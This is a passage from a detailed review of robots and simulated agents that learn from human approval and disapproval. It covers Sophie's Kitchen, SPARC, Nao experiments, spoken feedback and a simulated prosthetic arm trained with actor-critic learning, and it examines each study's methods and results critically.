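On average, 69.8 per cent of a player's rewards were positive. Most players gave more approval than disapproval even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie behaved correctly. The researchers checked this early period because they had first supposed that Sophie earned the positive rewards by improving.

They offer two explanations. One is that people treated Sophie like a pupil and used the messages partly to encourage it. Players may have felt bad about punishing it, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. The other is that disapproval seemed to have no effect. After a player sends −1, Sophie carries on as before, because the Q-learning update affects its behavior only when the same state recurs. The player may conclude that Sophie ignores negative messages and stop sending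 them.

The first study doesn't show which of these two explanations is right. If players gave up on disapproval because it did nothing, their early messages should have been more evenly divided. But the researchers report no breakdown finer than quarters of a half-hour session, and seven or eight minutes is long enough for players to decide that the red box has no effect. The interviews favour the encouragement explanation, though only a few people mentioned it.

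Advice probably also accounts for some of the surplus of positive rewards. A positive message on the empty bowl counted as a positive reward however badly Sophie had just behaved, and 15 of 18 players sent messages like this. The researchers treat guidance and positive bias as separate findings and do not estimate the overlap.

A later experiment tested the idea of encouragement more directly by letting players send a message to Sophie itself, separately from their judgments of its actions. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of the 2008 journal article on the project, this evened out the positive and negative rewards. *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* cites the same research as finding that a motivation button made people less likely to use the evaluation channel for encouragement. This implies that encouragement accounted for part of the surplus of positive rewards, but it doesn't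 show how large a part or rule out the other causes.

The bias evidently didn't prevent Sophie from learning, since many players succeeded. Later experiments showed that it can cause learners that give more weight to future rewards to fail at the task.

### A separate channel for advice

The researchers responded by changing the game so that one signal no longer carried several meanings. In the next version, players still sent rewards with the left mouse button, but could no longer attach them to particular objects. The right button drew a yellow square around an object, which the instructions described as directing Sophie's attention to it.

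Sophie's Q-learning algorithm used guidance to choose actions and reward to update its value estimates. Before each action, Sophie waited 1.5 seconds for guidance. If the player marked an object, Sophie chose at random among the actions that involved it, regardless of their estimated values. Otherwise, it chose as before. After the action, it waited for a reward and updated the table in the usual way.

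In many states, drawing Sophie's attention to an object with a yellow square was effectively a command, because Sophie could do only one thing with that object. When Sophie faced the shelf with nothing in its hands, all it could do with the bowl was pick it up. When it stood at the table holding flour, all it could do with the bowl was add the flour. The square could not make Sophie walk to another location, and it had no effect when placed on an object Sophie was not facing.

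To test the change, Thomaz trained Sophie herself in a shortened version of the task, ten times with guidance and ten times without. She gave a reward after every action and, in the guided runs, marked the right object at every opportunity. She also compared people from the campus who could give both guidance and rewards with a group who could only give rewards.

| Measure | Reduction with guidance, Thomaz as trainer | Reduction with guidance, recruited players |
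|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 30% | 49% |
| Actions needed | 39% | 55% |
| Attempts that ended in failure | 48% | 38% |
| Failures before the first success | 45% | 41% |
| Different states visited | 40% | 50% |

With guidance, the average number of actions fell from 816 to about 370 for the recruited players. Sophie also spent 72 per cent of its time in states on a reasonably short route to the cake, against 60 per cent without guidance. This matters for a robot in a real kitchen, because detours take time and some break things.

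MacQuarrie reports that the participants needed 39 per cent fewer actions, but in the thesis that figure belongs to Thomaz, who had built the system and followed a strict protocol. The players' own reduction was larger. Thomaz's rewards were already as regular as she could make them and the players' were not, so the players may have had more room to improve.

The improved system no longer learns from approval and disapproval alone, and part of the gain came from players choosing Sophie's actions. Guidance was given its own button partly to make the rewards more accurate, but the comparison does not show whether they became so. Researchers later used the combination of reward and guidance on a physical robot, Nao.

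### Showing doubt, and taking back mistakes

Thomaz also tested two changes to what the player could see. She ran these tests on the web, with players recruited from MIT mailing lists and the classified-ad site Craigslist. To keep sessions between 5 and 15 minutes, she removed the bowl and spoon, so Sophie only had to put flour and eggs in the tray and put the tray in the oven. Instead of a fee, players got entries in a raffle for $100 at Amazon.

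In one version, Sophie looked at objects before acting. It turned for one second towards the object of each action whose estimate was close to the best. Sophie therefore looked around for a while when four options were equally good, and acted almost at once when one was clearly best. The researchers hoped this would show players when Sophie needed their advice.

More than 75 people played this version of the game, and the test of gaze compares about 50 of them, all of whom could give guidance. With gaze, the share of guidance that players gave when Sophie had three or more actions to choose from rose from 36 to 48 per cent, and the share they gave when she had three or fewer fell from 85 to 79 per cent. (Choices among exactly three actions count in both shares, so the figures add up to more than 100.) Both differences were statistically significant, though modest.

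Thomaz takes this as evidence that players read Sophie's uncertainty from its gaze, but the delay may explain some of the result. Each glance took a second, so players had more time to click when Sophie was uncertain. In the version without gaze, the wait was always the same. Separating the two effects would have required a version in which Sophie paused for longer when uncertain but stared straight ahead. The test also measured only when people gave advice, not whether Sophie learned faster as a result.

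The other change gave disapproval an immediate, visible effect. In the original game, a negative reward only lowered an estimate. Thomaz argues that a person who disapproves of an action usually means both that it was wrong and that the learner should now correct it. In the new version, any reward below −0.25 still lowered the estimate, but Sophie also reversed the action if it could. It put down what it had picked up, picked up what it had put down, or walked back the way it had come. It could not reverse the use of one object on another, such as adding eggs to batter.

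Thomaz compared this "undo" response with the original one among 97 web players, who had only the reward channel.

| Average per player | Original response | With undo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 | 37% |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.4 | 3.9 | 40% |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 | 21% |
| Actions in the whole session | 256 | 224 | 12% |

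The reduction in total actions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.095). The other reductions are statistically significant, and Sophie also visited fewer different states.

Of all the changes, this one stays closest to teaching by approval alone, since the player still sends only a number. The robot now interprets disapproval partly as guidance to "go back", which the player can send without learning a new control. The result is good for such a small change, although the shortened kitchen made it easier to obtain. Reversal works when most actions have an opposite, as they do here, but it doesn't help after an action that can't be undone, such as dropping a plate.

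The undo response also made it possible to test the second explanation of positive bias, that players avoided the red box because it seemed to do nothing. If that was the reason, they should have used it more once it had an effect, as Thomaz and her colleagues predicted when they planned the change. But the comparison in the thesis covers failures, actions and states, not the balance of positive and negative rewards. MacQuarrie records that undo helped players feel that Sophie was not ignoring their disapproval, which is consistent with the explanation but does not confirm it.

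### A comparison with direct control

About ten years later, a group based at Plymouth University rebuilt the kitchen from the published descriptions. In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) compared the original method with their own, called SPARC. Their 40 participants knew less about machine learning than the MIT players, which makes them the better sample by the stricter sense of "non-expert". They rated their familiarity with machine learning at 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, a fifth of the way up, whereas the MIT players had put themselves nearly halfway up their scale.

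Under SPARC, Sophie looks at the object or location it is about to act on and waits two seconds. If the teacher does nothing, Sophie goes ahead, and the algorithm records a reward of 0.25. If the teacher clicks on something else, Sophie acts on that instead, and the algorithm records 0.5. The teacher never gives a reward directly. The algorithm treats inaction as approval, and a correction shows Sophie the right action as well as rejecting the wrong one.

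Senft and colleagues' version of the older method included Thomaz's three additions (guidance, gaze and undo) and the programmed rewards of +1 for a cake, −1 for a disaster and −0.04 for any other step. Participants trained Sophie in three sessions with each method, and half of the participants started with SPARC. Each session lasted up to 25 minutes and ended with a test, scored from 0 to 6 by how many of the main baking steps Sophie completed.

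SPARC did better than the older method on almost everything. Test scores were higher in every session, and Sophie had fewer disasters in training. In the first session, the median teaching time was 9 minutes with SPARC and 16 with the older method. Participants rated SPARC as less work. Only five of them (12.5 per cent) managed to train Sophie with the older method.

That is a sharp drop from 17 out of 18. Senft and colleagues attribute it mainly to the participants, who knew less about machine learning and did not consistently reward correct actions. This is plausible, particularly since one of the researchers, following an optimal strategy, succeeded with the older method five times out of five. But Senft and colleagues also changed the learner, using a variant of Q-learning that does not pass reward back from later steps to earlier ones, so that whatever Sophie learned would come from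 the teacher. They acknowledge that ordinary Q-learning would have performed better.

The difference matters most when a teacher forgets to praise. Suppose Sophie takes a correct action while all its estimates are still 0, and the teacher sends nothing. The built-in −0.04 pushes the estimate for that action just below 0. In the rebuilt game, Sophie always took the action with the highest estimate, so it would try something else next time. In the original game, the prediction term could easily outweigh so small a penalty once a later step had earned a reward. In the rebuilt game, later rewards did not raise the estimates for earlier steps, so each step of a long recipe needed its own praise. SPARC avoided this problem because its algorithm gave a reward of 0.25 when the teacher stayed silent.

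Pay also differed, with the MIT players earning more if Sophie baked more of the cake and the Plymouth participants receiving an hourly rate. Any of these differences could have lowered the success rate, and the experiment was not designed to separate their effects.

It also does not test teaching by reward alone. One group of sessions combined human reward with guidance, undo and programmed reward, and the other replaced human reward with commands and corrections. The results are good evidence that novices teach a fixed sequence of steps better when they can choose the steps. They also show that a guidance button is not enough to make a learner succeed when its teachers reward it irregularly, at least if the learner cannot pass reward back to earlier steps. We still don't know whether the same 40 people could have taught an ordinary Q-learner with approval and disapproval alone. The MIT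 study is more encouraging on that point, but its players were more expert.

Of the 40 participants, 38 preferred the SPARC robot, and half of all participants gave reasons related to control. But ten thought the older method was more natural, and one of them called it "more like real learning".

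## Nao: the same teaching method on a physical robot

A few years before Sophie's Kitchen, two research groups borrowed a technique from dog trainers to teach artificial animals. In clicker training, the trainer first follows each click of a small metal device with a treat, 20 to 50 times, until the dog gets excited at the sound. After that, a click signals that the dog is on the right track, and the dog gets a treat only when it does exactly what the trainer wants. *Robotic clicker training* (Kaplan, Oudeyer, Kubinyi and colleagues, 2002) adapted this method to AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot dog. The patent *Training of autonomous robots* describes a version in which the word "good" serves as the click, and a pat on the head or the word "Bravo" as the treat. AIBO has a large stock of ready-made behaviours, and a graph specifies which behaviours can follow each one and with what probability.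 To teach AIBO to dig, the trainer says "good" when it happens to sit down, stays silent when it pushes with both front legs, says "good" again when it lifts a paw as if to wave, and says "Bravo" when it digs. She then adds a command word. The next time AIBO hears that word, it sits, waves and digs, and if no "Bravo" follows, it tries shorter versions of the sequence.

A click therefore influences what the robot does next, whereas a reward in Q-learning changes only the estimate for the action just taken. After "good", AIBO tries behaviours that lie close to the last one in the graph. The method keeps no estimates of return and has no signal for disapproval. Blumberg and colleagues (2002) stayed closer to reinforcement learning in *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, which describes an animated dog that people could also train with clicks. A plain Q-learner starts with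 fixed lists of states and actions and learns only the values of their combinations. The dog could add to both lists by learning to recognise new sounds as commands and to put together new movements.

### Sorting objects at a table

Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, returned to Q-learning. They used a Nao, a small humanoid robot made by Aldebaran, to test the method that Thomaz and Breazeal had developed with Sophie, in which the teacher rewards past actions and can give guidance about the next one. They describe this as the first study of the method on a real robot. Suay's 2016 thesis at Worcester Polytechnic Institute describes the experiments more fully.

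The Nao sat at a table with two cups on it. The experimenter put magnetic objects in front of it one at a time, and it had to sort the plain ones from the patterned ones. One of its eleven actions was to take a picture of the table, and the other ten were to pick up, put down, drop, move left and move right with either hand. Sorting an object correctly took at least four actions: taking the picture, picking up the object, moving it sideways and dropping it in the cup. Only one hand could reach each cup, so if the robot picked up an object with the wrong hand, it had to put the object down and pick it up with the other.

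The teacher followed all this on a computer screen, through a fixed webcam. Left-clicking brought up a bar for giving a reward between −1 and +1, and right-clicking on one of five marked boxes gave guidance. Three boxes covered zones of the table and two covered the robot's shoulders, and each limited the next action to a short list. Suay gave every box at least two actions so that guidance would not amount to a command, as it often had with Sophie. Physical limits could still narrow the choice. The Nao could not pick anything up before it had taken a picture, so when its hands were empty, the box for the middle of the table presumably left taking a picture as its only option.

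All of the reward came from the teacher, with none of the built-in penalties that Sophie received. If the teacher did nothing, the algorithm recorded a 0. The learning rate (0.3) and discount factor (0.75) were the same as Sophie's. Every estimate started at 0.5, which makes silence slightly discouraging. When the robot tries an action for the first time and arrives in a state that is also new, the prediction term is 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375. Approval then moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.76, silence moves it to 0.46, and disapproval moves it to 0.16. After silence, the action's estimate is slightly lower than those of untried actions, so a robot that prefers high estimates will try one of those next time.

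### Why the first version took over 80 minutes

At first, the robot chose its actions at random, but was more likely to choose those with higher estimates. Suay and Chernova interpreted the published description of Sophie's algorithm this way. In preliminary tests, the robot needed more than 80 minutes to learn even the simpler of two versions of the task.

The reason is probably that this rule makes too little use of what the robot has learned. Suppose one of the eleven actions has earned approval and has an estimate of 0.76, while the others are still at 0.5. A robot that chooses in proportion to the estimates will take the approved action 13 per cent of the time (0.76 / (0.76 + 10 × 0.5)), compared with 9 per cent if it had learned nothing. Even if the teacher has disapproved of all ten others, lowering each estimate to 0.16, the robot will take the approved action only 32 per cent of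 the time. A simulated robot can make up for this by acting quickly. The Nao took eight to ten seconds per action, so it could take only 500 or 600 actions in 80 minutes.

Suay and Chernova replaced this rule with *ε-greedy* selection, in which the robot picks an action at random with a small probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. With ε at 0.1, the approved action in the example has a 91 per cent chance of being chosen. In the experiments, ε started at 0.1 and shrank to 0 over the first 50 actions in the simpler version of the task and over the first 100 in the harder one. This gives two or three random choices in the simpler version and about five in the harder one. After that, the robot tried something different only when the estimate for its preferred action fell below another action's, so the teacher's disapproval was the main source of exploration.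 Learning times for the simpler version dropped to less than 20 minutes.

### Four experiments with a single trainer

The two versions differed in how the robot described an object. In the small version, the software counted distinctive points in the picture and labelled the object "patterned" if there were more than 50, and "plain" otherwise. Together with the positions of the hands and the object, this gave 360 states. In the large version, the software used four rough measurements (the number of distinctive points, smoothness, entropy and apparent size), which gave 6,480 states. The robot now treated a green magnet and a yellow one as different kinds of object, and its description of the same magnet could change if the magnet lay at a slightly different angle. Because a Q-table does not generalise across states, the robot had to learn what to do with each description separately.

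Suay trained the robot three times with guidance and three times without. Training stopped when the robot had correctly sorted three objects into each cup without help.

| Average of three runs | Small, with guidance | Small, reward only | Large, with guidance | Large, reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (minutes) | 14 | 18 | 31 | 55 |
| Actions | 82 | 135 | 201 | 367 |
| Different states visited | 11 | 22 | 43 | 69 |
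| Sum of rewards | +17 | −45 | +58 | −75 |

Guidance cut training time by 22 per cent in the small version and by 44 per cent in the large one. Suay and Chernova conclude that guidance helps more as the number of states grows. The training times support this, but guidance cut the number of states visited by 48 per cent in the small version and only 38 per cent in the large one. Two sizes with three runs each are also weak evidence of a trend.

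The reward-only runs matter more for teaching by approval because they show a physical robot learning a short task in 18 minutes from one person's approval and disapproval, with no other reward and no instructions. The large version of the task had 18 times as many possible states, but the robot visited only about three times as many and needed 2.7 times as many actions. It never reached most of the possible states because the teacher's feedback kept it near the right sequence.

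That feedback followed a strict protocol. Suay rewarded each of the first 20 actions, and after that responded only when the robot made a mistake, then also rewarded the next five actions. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, point out that the trainer was an author of the study who followed a predetermined rule, giving positive reward for desired actions and negative reward for all others. Suay likewise calls this a best-case scenario, in which a roboticist taught the robot after a lot of practice. The experiments therefore test the algorithm and not teaching by non-experts, since a program that knew the right action in every state could have given much the same feedback. For this reason, Knox and colleagues claim that their own work with the robot Nexi was the first to train a robot purely by free-form human reward.

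The rule also explains the negative sums in the table. Sophie's players had given mostly positive rewards even while she was doing badly, and Suay finds it interesting that the balance here was negative without guidance. But these trainers had to punish every mistake and could not reward the robot just to encourage it, so the sums reflect how often it went wrong and don't measure how people prefer to teach.

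After the first 20 actions, Suay stayed silent when the robot made no mistakes, and this slowly weakened what it had learned. If every estimate along the correct route is 0.76, each silent pass multiplies it by 1 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.75), or 0.925. After six such passes the estimates are below 0.5, and an action the robot has never tried looks better. Under the protocol, Suay would then correct the resulting mistake and raise the estimates again. The final test was too short to show whether the robot would have kept sorting correctly for an hour with nobody watching.

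### Ten minutes with 31 other people

Suay, Toris and Chernova (2012), in *A Practical Comparison of Three Robot Learning from Demonstration Algorithm*, then gave the method to people who had not built it. They recruited 31 participants aged 18 to 35 from the area around the institute. Toris, Suay and Chernova (2012), in a two-page conference version with almost the same title, call the participants non-experts. But six described themselves as expert roboticists and 14 as novices, while 11 had no background in robotics. These answers don't show how many could program, so the group only partly meets the stricter definition of a lay teacher.

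The Nao had to clear a small table of three battery-powered toy bugs, which crawled around and turned when they hit something. It could pick up a bug with a magnet in its right hand, sweep bugs towards the pick-up point with a brush in its left, or wait for a second. Its state was the position of the nearest bug in the camera image. For the Q-learner, the researchers divided the image into a grid of 100 squares. Waiting was the right action in 77 per cent of the image, sweeping in 12.5 per cent and picking up in 10.4 per cent.

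Each participant taught the task in three ways, for ten minutes each and in varying order:

- with rewards and guidance, using the same Q-learning method as before;
- with Behavior Networks, by moving the robot's arms through the task by hand;
- with Confidence-Based Autonomy, in which the robot requested help when it was unsure, and the participant chose its next action or corrected the last one.

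With rewards and guidance, the robot learned the right action for at most about 22 per cent of the positions. In an example that Suay presents as successful, only about a fifth of the squares had one action with a higher estimate than all the others. In the rest, the robot would have chosen at random.

Ten minutes was probably too short for this algorithm, whoever was teaching. Picking up took about nine seconds and sweeping about five, so a robot that used its three actions equally often could perform at most 120 in a session. The table had 300 entries, and the bugs did not visit all parts of it equally. But the researchers, who knew how the algorithms worked, taught the task with all three methods in the same ten minutes, so part of the difference must lie in the teaching. Many participants saw no improvement until near the end, and some of them stopped giving rewards or changed how they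 gave them to get more of a response, whereas an expert would have expected the delay and carried on.

Participants who gave more rewards tended to get somewhat better results, with a correlation of 0.35 between the number of rewards and the share of correct positions. Suay concludes that the number of rewards accounted for about 35 per cent of the improvement, but the share of variation explained is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives 12 per cent. Participants were also poor judges of how well the robot had learned. Their ratings hardly correlated with its accuracy (0.16), perhaps because nearly all the robots did badly.

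Participants taught picking up and sweeping most accurately with Confidence-Based Autonomy, and many liked being able to give the robot direct commands. Teaching with rewards and guidance was second most accurate for those two actions. Nobody managed to teach sweeping with Behavior Networks. Some robots taught that way still scored 77 per cent overall just by waiting, which shows a weakness of the measure, since a robot that always waits catches nothing.

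Suay nevertheless judges that rewards and guidance fitted people's natural behaviour better than the other two methods. Participants approved of most correct actions, disapproved of most incorrect ones, and used guidance to narrow the robot's choice, as the algorithm assumes. This was the researchers' impression, not a measurement, and it covers only whether people gave the right kind of signal, not whether they gave enough signals or kept to the same standard. When asked for comments, participants most often wanted to know what the robot was sensing and had understood, and to be able to talk to it.

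### Spoken approval on top of a programmed reward

A group in Mexico had already let people talk to a robot that was learning. Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor Pineda (2010), in *Dynamic reward shaping*, trained a robot by voice with a fixed vocabulary. León, Morales and colleagues (2011), in *Teaching a robot to perform task through imitation and on-line feedback*, extended the approach to a robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it down somewhere else. Some of the words were commands for an action, and others were verdicts that the software converted into numbers. In both systems, the learner added these numbers to a programmed reward:

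R = R_RL + R_user

Here R_RL is the programmed reward for the task and R_user is the reward from the person's voice. If the user says nothing, the robot can still learn the task from R_RL, but more slowly. The Nao, by contrast, had nothing to learn from when its teacher was silent. The programmed reward also makes the learner more tolerant of the user's mistakes. León and colleagues argue that it will still learn an adequate policy if the user's rewards are correct on average.

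A user also taught the arm by first demonstrating the task by hand in front of a Kinect, a cheap depth camera. The demonstration set the starting values of the Q-table. In two of the four conditions, the learner also practised in a simulator before using the real arm.

| What the arm learned from | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Programmed reward only | 269 |
| Programmed reward and demonstration | 189 |
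| Programmed reward, demonstration and simulation | 118 |
| All of these and voice feedback | 59 |

The last two rows differ only in the voice feedback, which halved the time. That feedback included commands as well as approval, so the share of the saving due to approval is unknown. León and colleagues hoped that non-experts could teach robots this way, but they do not say who gave the feedback in their experiment or how many people did.

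## A simulated prosthetic arm trained with key presses

The Nao chose from a short list of actions and took several seconds over each. The controller of a motorised artificial arm must instead set a speed for every joint many times a second, based on the electrical activity of the wearer's muscles. Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011), in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, taught a learner to do this for two joints of a simulated arm. In one of their two experiments, all of the reward came from a person pressing keys to approve or disapprove.

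### From muscle signals to joint movements

A contracting muscle produces a small voltage that electrodes on the skin can detect. A recording of this voltage is an electromyogram (EMG), and an artificial limb that responds to it is a *myoelectric* prosthesis.

In the simplest design, a joint turns when the signal from one muscle passes a threshold. Freitag, Zbinden and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Myoelectric Control through Reinforcement Learning in a Game Environment*, explain that amputees have few muscle signals, and these are often hard to separate. The controller therefore tends to rely on two opposing muscle groups, and the wearer has to switch it from one joint to the next. Other designs learn to recognise movements from examples, which the wearer has to record by repeating every movement on instruction. Muscles may behave differently in these sessions than in daily life.

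Most controllers of either kind do not adapt when the wearer's body or wishes change. New wearers often need repeated recalibration with a physiotherapist, and Pilarski and colleagues say that most amputees cannot improve their controllers outside the clinic. Even in the clinic, a wish such as "zip up my new backpack" is hard to express as control settings. But the wearer can approve or disapprove just by seeing whether the arm is doing what she wants.

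### What the learner could observe

The muscle signals came from one able-bodied person, with electrodes over the biceps, the triceps and the muscles that bend the wrist each way. Every ten seconds, the researchers cued this person to reach, relax or retract the arm. They made two recordings of about five minutes each on different days, one for training and one for testing. The learner went through the training recording repeatedly and never worked with live signals.

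The arm was a simulation of the AX-12 Smart Arm, an inexpensive robot arm about half the size of a human one. The activities of reaching, relaxing and retracting each had a target angle for the elbow and another for the wrist. The learner had to recognise the activity from the muscle signals, move both joints to their target angles and hold them there.

It observed the current angles of the two joints, the difference in activity between biceps and triceps, and the difference between the two groups of wrist muscles. All four quantities vary continuously, which rules out a table, as it did for Cobot. The researchers used *tile coding*, which covers the range of possible states with grids. Their coarsest grid divided each quantity into 5 parts, which makes 5⁴, or 625, cells. Finer grids divided each quantity into 8, 12 and 20 parts, and had 4,096, 20,736 and 160,000 cells. The learner used 25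 copies of each grid, all slightly offset from one another. Every cell is a feature, with the value 1 when the current state lies in it and 0 otherwise. One further feature is always 1, so the total number is

25 × (625 + 4,096 + 20,736 + 160,000) + 1 = 4,636,426

A state lies in exactly one cell of each of the 100 grids, so only 101 features are active at any time. The large cells let the learner apply what it learns in one state to broadly similar ones, while the small cells let it respond differently to states that are almost the same.

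### One step of the actor-critic

The learner ran through the algorithm once after every 5 milliseconds of recorded signal. The actor had a separate set of weights for each joint, and both joints shared one critic. In the steps below, x(s) is the list of feature values in state s. V(s) is the critic's prediction of the return from that state, calculated by adding up the critic's weights for the active features.

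1. The actor adds up its first set of weights for the active features. The result, μ (mu), is the average speed command for this state.
2. It adds up a second set of weights and calculates the spread, σ (sigma) = 1023 × e^sum.
3. It draws a command, a, at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. About two thirds of draws lie within one σ of the mean.
4. The joint moves at that speed, and the learner receives a reward r and observes the new state s′.
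5. The critic calculates the prediction error: δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).
6. The critic updates its trace z, a fading record of recently active features, and then its weights v: z ← λz + x(s), and v ← v + α₁δz.
7. The actor updates the weights for the mean in a similar way: z_μ ← λz_μ + (a − μ)x(s), and w_μ ← w_μ + α₂δz_μ.
8. It also updates the weights for the spread: z_σ ← λz_σ + [(a − μ)²/σ² − 1]x(s), and w_σ ← w_σ + α₂δz_σ.
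9. The new state becomes the current one, and the cycle starts again.

All weights and traces start at 0. The learning rates are 0.1/101 for the critic (α₁) and 0.01/101 for the actor (α₂). The division by 101 accounts for the 101 active weights, whose changes add up.

Suppose that on the first step the actor draws a command of 500, about half the maximum speed of 1023. The prediction error then equals the trainer's reward, +0.5 or −0.5.

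| | Before | After approval | After disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return, V(s) | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Mean command, μ | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Spread, σ | 1023 | 1019 | 1027 |

Approval moves the mean towards the command that the actor tried, and disapproval moves it away. The change to the spread depends on how far the command was from the mean. The command of 500 was within one standard deviation, so approval narrowed the spread. If it had been more than one standard deviation away, approval would have widened the spread, and the actor would have tried such commands more often.

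At the start, the spread is so wide that the arm moves almost at random. By the end of one run with human reward, it had shrunk to about 1 for the relaxed posture, under 200 for reaching and under 400 for retracting. The spread narrows because, once the mean is about right, commands close to it receive more reward than the critic predicted and distant ones receive less. The arm then behaves more regularly, which makes its reward easier to predict. Pilarski and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the critic's improving predictions, but a small prediction error by itself means only that the weights change little.

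The fading records in steps 6 to 8, called *eligibility traces*, give recent steps a share of the credit for a reward. The parameter λ (lambda) was 0.3, so the share falls to 0.3 for the step before the reward, 0.09 for the one before that, and less than 0.01 four steps back, which is only 20 milliseconds earlier. At 200 steps per second, the discount factor of 0.99 halves the value of a reward for every third of a second it lies in the future, so even this learner gave little weight to distant rewards.

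### How long does a key press last?

The trainer watched a three-dimensional picture of the arm with the target posture superimposed on it. One key gave a reward of +0.5 and another gave −0.5. The reward was 0 at all other times.

A person who responds in half a second is 100 steps late, and even a fast typist leaves nearly all steps without a reward. Pilarski and colleagues therefore stretched each key press over the following steps. They print the rule as

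rₜ₊₁ = 0.01rₜ + r_h

where r_h is the new signal from the trainer, if there is one. Under this rule, the reward fades almost at once. A reward of 0.5 falls to 0.005 on the next step and to 0.00005 on the one after, so a key press is worth 0.505 in total, only 1 per cent more than without any stretching.

The researchers nevertheless report that without the extension, prediction errors stayed high and kept the learner from settling on an accurate policy. An extra 1 per cent could hardly have made that difference. They may have meant that the reward *loses* 1 per cent per step. It would then fall from 0.5 to 0.18 after half a second, and a single key press would be worth about 50 in total. That is a guess, and later papers from the same laboratory do not settle it. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, print the same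 rule with the same 0.01.

The following year, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning based Embodied Agents Modelling Human Users*, replaced the trainer with a program and tested much slower fading, with 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 of the reward left after each step. The learner's average error was smallest (0.12 radians) in a setting with 0.5 and largest (0.38) in one with 0.9, compared with 0.22 when it received no feedback. But the two settings also differed in how often the program gave feedback and how often that feedback was correct. Strangely, it was correct 60 per cent of the time in the best setting and 90 per cent in the worst. With only seven runs of one setting and four of the other, the results are a poor guide to how much of the reward should be left after each step.

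Whatever the value, stretching applies the reward to steps after the key press, although the trainer was responding to something before it. (TAMER, the method described next, instead spreads credit backwards over the steps that the trainer may have had in mind.) This error was less harmful here because the arm was supposed to hold each posture for about ten seconds, so approval that arrived half a second late usually still applied to the same posture. It would do more harm in a task with quick movements.

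### Programmed reward and human reward compared

Pilarski and colleagues ran two separate experiments. The first used a programmed reward, and the second used only reward from a human trainer. Freitag and colleagues describe the learning as guided at first by closeness to the desired angle and then by human feedback, which could suggest that one learner received both kinds of reward.

| | Programmed reward | Human reward |
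|---|---|---|
| Positive reward | +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of their targets | +0.5 for a key press |
| Negative reward | −0.5 at all other times | −0.5 for a key press |
| Training steps | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Length of signal at 5 ms per step | 62.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Trainer's time | None | Under 10 minutes |

In both experiments, the learner first controlled each joint alone for 100,000 steps while the simulator moved the other joint correctly. The learner then controlled both joints together. Starting with one joint at a time sped up learning and made the trainer's job easier, since she had only one joint to judge. The trainer needed less than 10 minutes for 25 minutes' worth of signal, so the simulation must have run faster than real time or continued for part of the session without her. If it ran faster, her half-second delay amounted to at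 least 250 steps.

The results are plots of the elbow and wrist angles over time, with a band marked around each target. With either kind of reward, the joints followed their targets for most of the period, both on the training recording and on the test recording from another day, so the learner had not just memorised one set of signals. The researchers add that further human training reduced the remaining variation and sharpened the transitions between postures.

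The plots give no figures for the error, the share of time on target or the variation between runs. They show that human reward was enough to train a usable policy, but not whether that policy was better or worse than the one trained with programmed reward. A fair comparison would also need the same number of steps and the same size of reward for both.

In the plots for human reward, the arm sometimes consistently holds a posture slightly above or below the target. Pilarski and colleagues attribute this largely to the trainer's choices, because the trainer judges by eye when a posture is close enough. They see this as a benefit because it lets users set their own standard. But here the trainer had been shown exactly where the arm should be, so an offset could equally be a mistake. Only a user with her own goal could say whether an offset was a choice or a mistake.

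### What was tested and what was hoped for

The summary of the 2011 paper calls the method "well suited for use by both patients and clinical staff", but the experiment did not test this. It used recorded signals from one able-bodied person and a simulated arm, with no amputee and no comparison of different trainers. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues, 2017) later reported that the approval and disapproval came from someone "with full knowledge of the assistant's learning capacity". The experiment is therefore an example of learning from human reward, but not from a non-expert teacher.

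A recording also can't respond to the arm. Real wearers would change how they tense their muscles as they got used to the controller, and the controller would be adapting to them at the same time. Pilarski and colleagues expected this to help, because practised users produce more regular signals, but they left it for future work.

Pilarski and colleagues warn that inconsistent reward can spoil a good policy. If the trainer's rewards change sharply, the critic's predictions become wrong again. The researchers expect the spread of commands to widen, so that the arm starts to experiment. This is useful when the wearer's muscles or wishes have changed, but harmful when the trainer has become tired or careless. By the update rule, however, the spread widens only if unusual commands now do better than usual ones. A drop in reward that is the same for every command leaves the spread unchanged on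 average. Erratic rewards can still push the mean command away from a good value. One remedy is to switch learning off after training, but then the arm can't keep adapting, and adaptation was the reason for using this method. The researchers would have preferred a way to keep the reward consistent while the person is paying less attention.

### Moving and judging at the same time

In the 2011 experiment, the muscle signals came from a recording, so the trainer only had to watch and press keys. An amputee would have to produce the signals and give feedback at the same time. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) tested this with one healthy 28-year-old man, who wore an EMG armband and trained a Nao robot. The robot moved one elbow back and forth in a fixed pattern, and the learner had to make the other elbow follow. The man supplied the muscle signal by flexing and relaxing his wrist in time with the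 movement, and he pressed keys to reward (+1) or punish (−0.5) the learner.

The researchers compared four sources of reward:

- a programmed reward of +1 on target and −0.5 otherwise;
- a programmed reward whose penalty grew with the distance from the target;
- the man's key presses alone;
- the key presses added to the programmed reward with the fixed penalty.

The learner had the largest errors when it relied on key presses alone. Mathewson and Pilarski attributed this to noise in human reward and possible errors in how they had spread it over time. Those errors could have been serious, because the learner took about 33 steps a second. With the printed value of 0.01, someone who pressed a key once a second would leave 32 of every 33 steps with almost no reward, while the programmed rewards covered every step.

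Adding key presses to the programmed reward with the fixed penalty seemed to reduce the error, but this is preliminary evidence from one man. He had to concentrate hard, and the researchers note that distraction or confusion about what a key meant could make the feedback unreliable.

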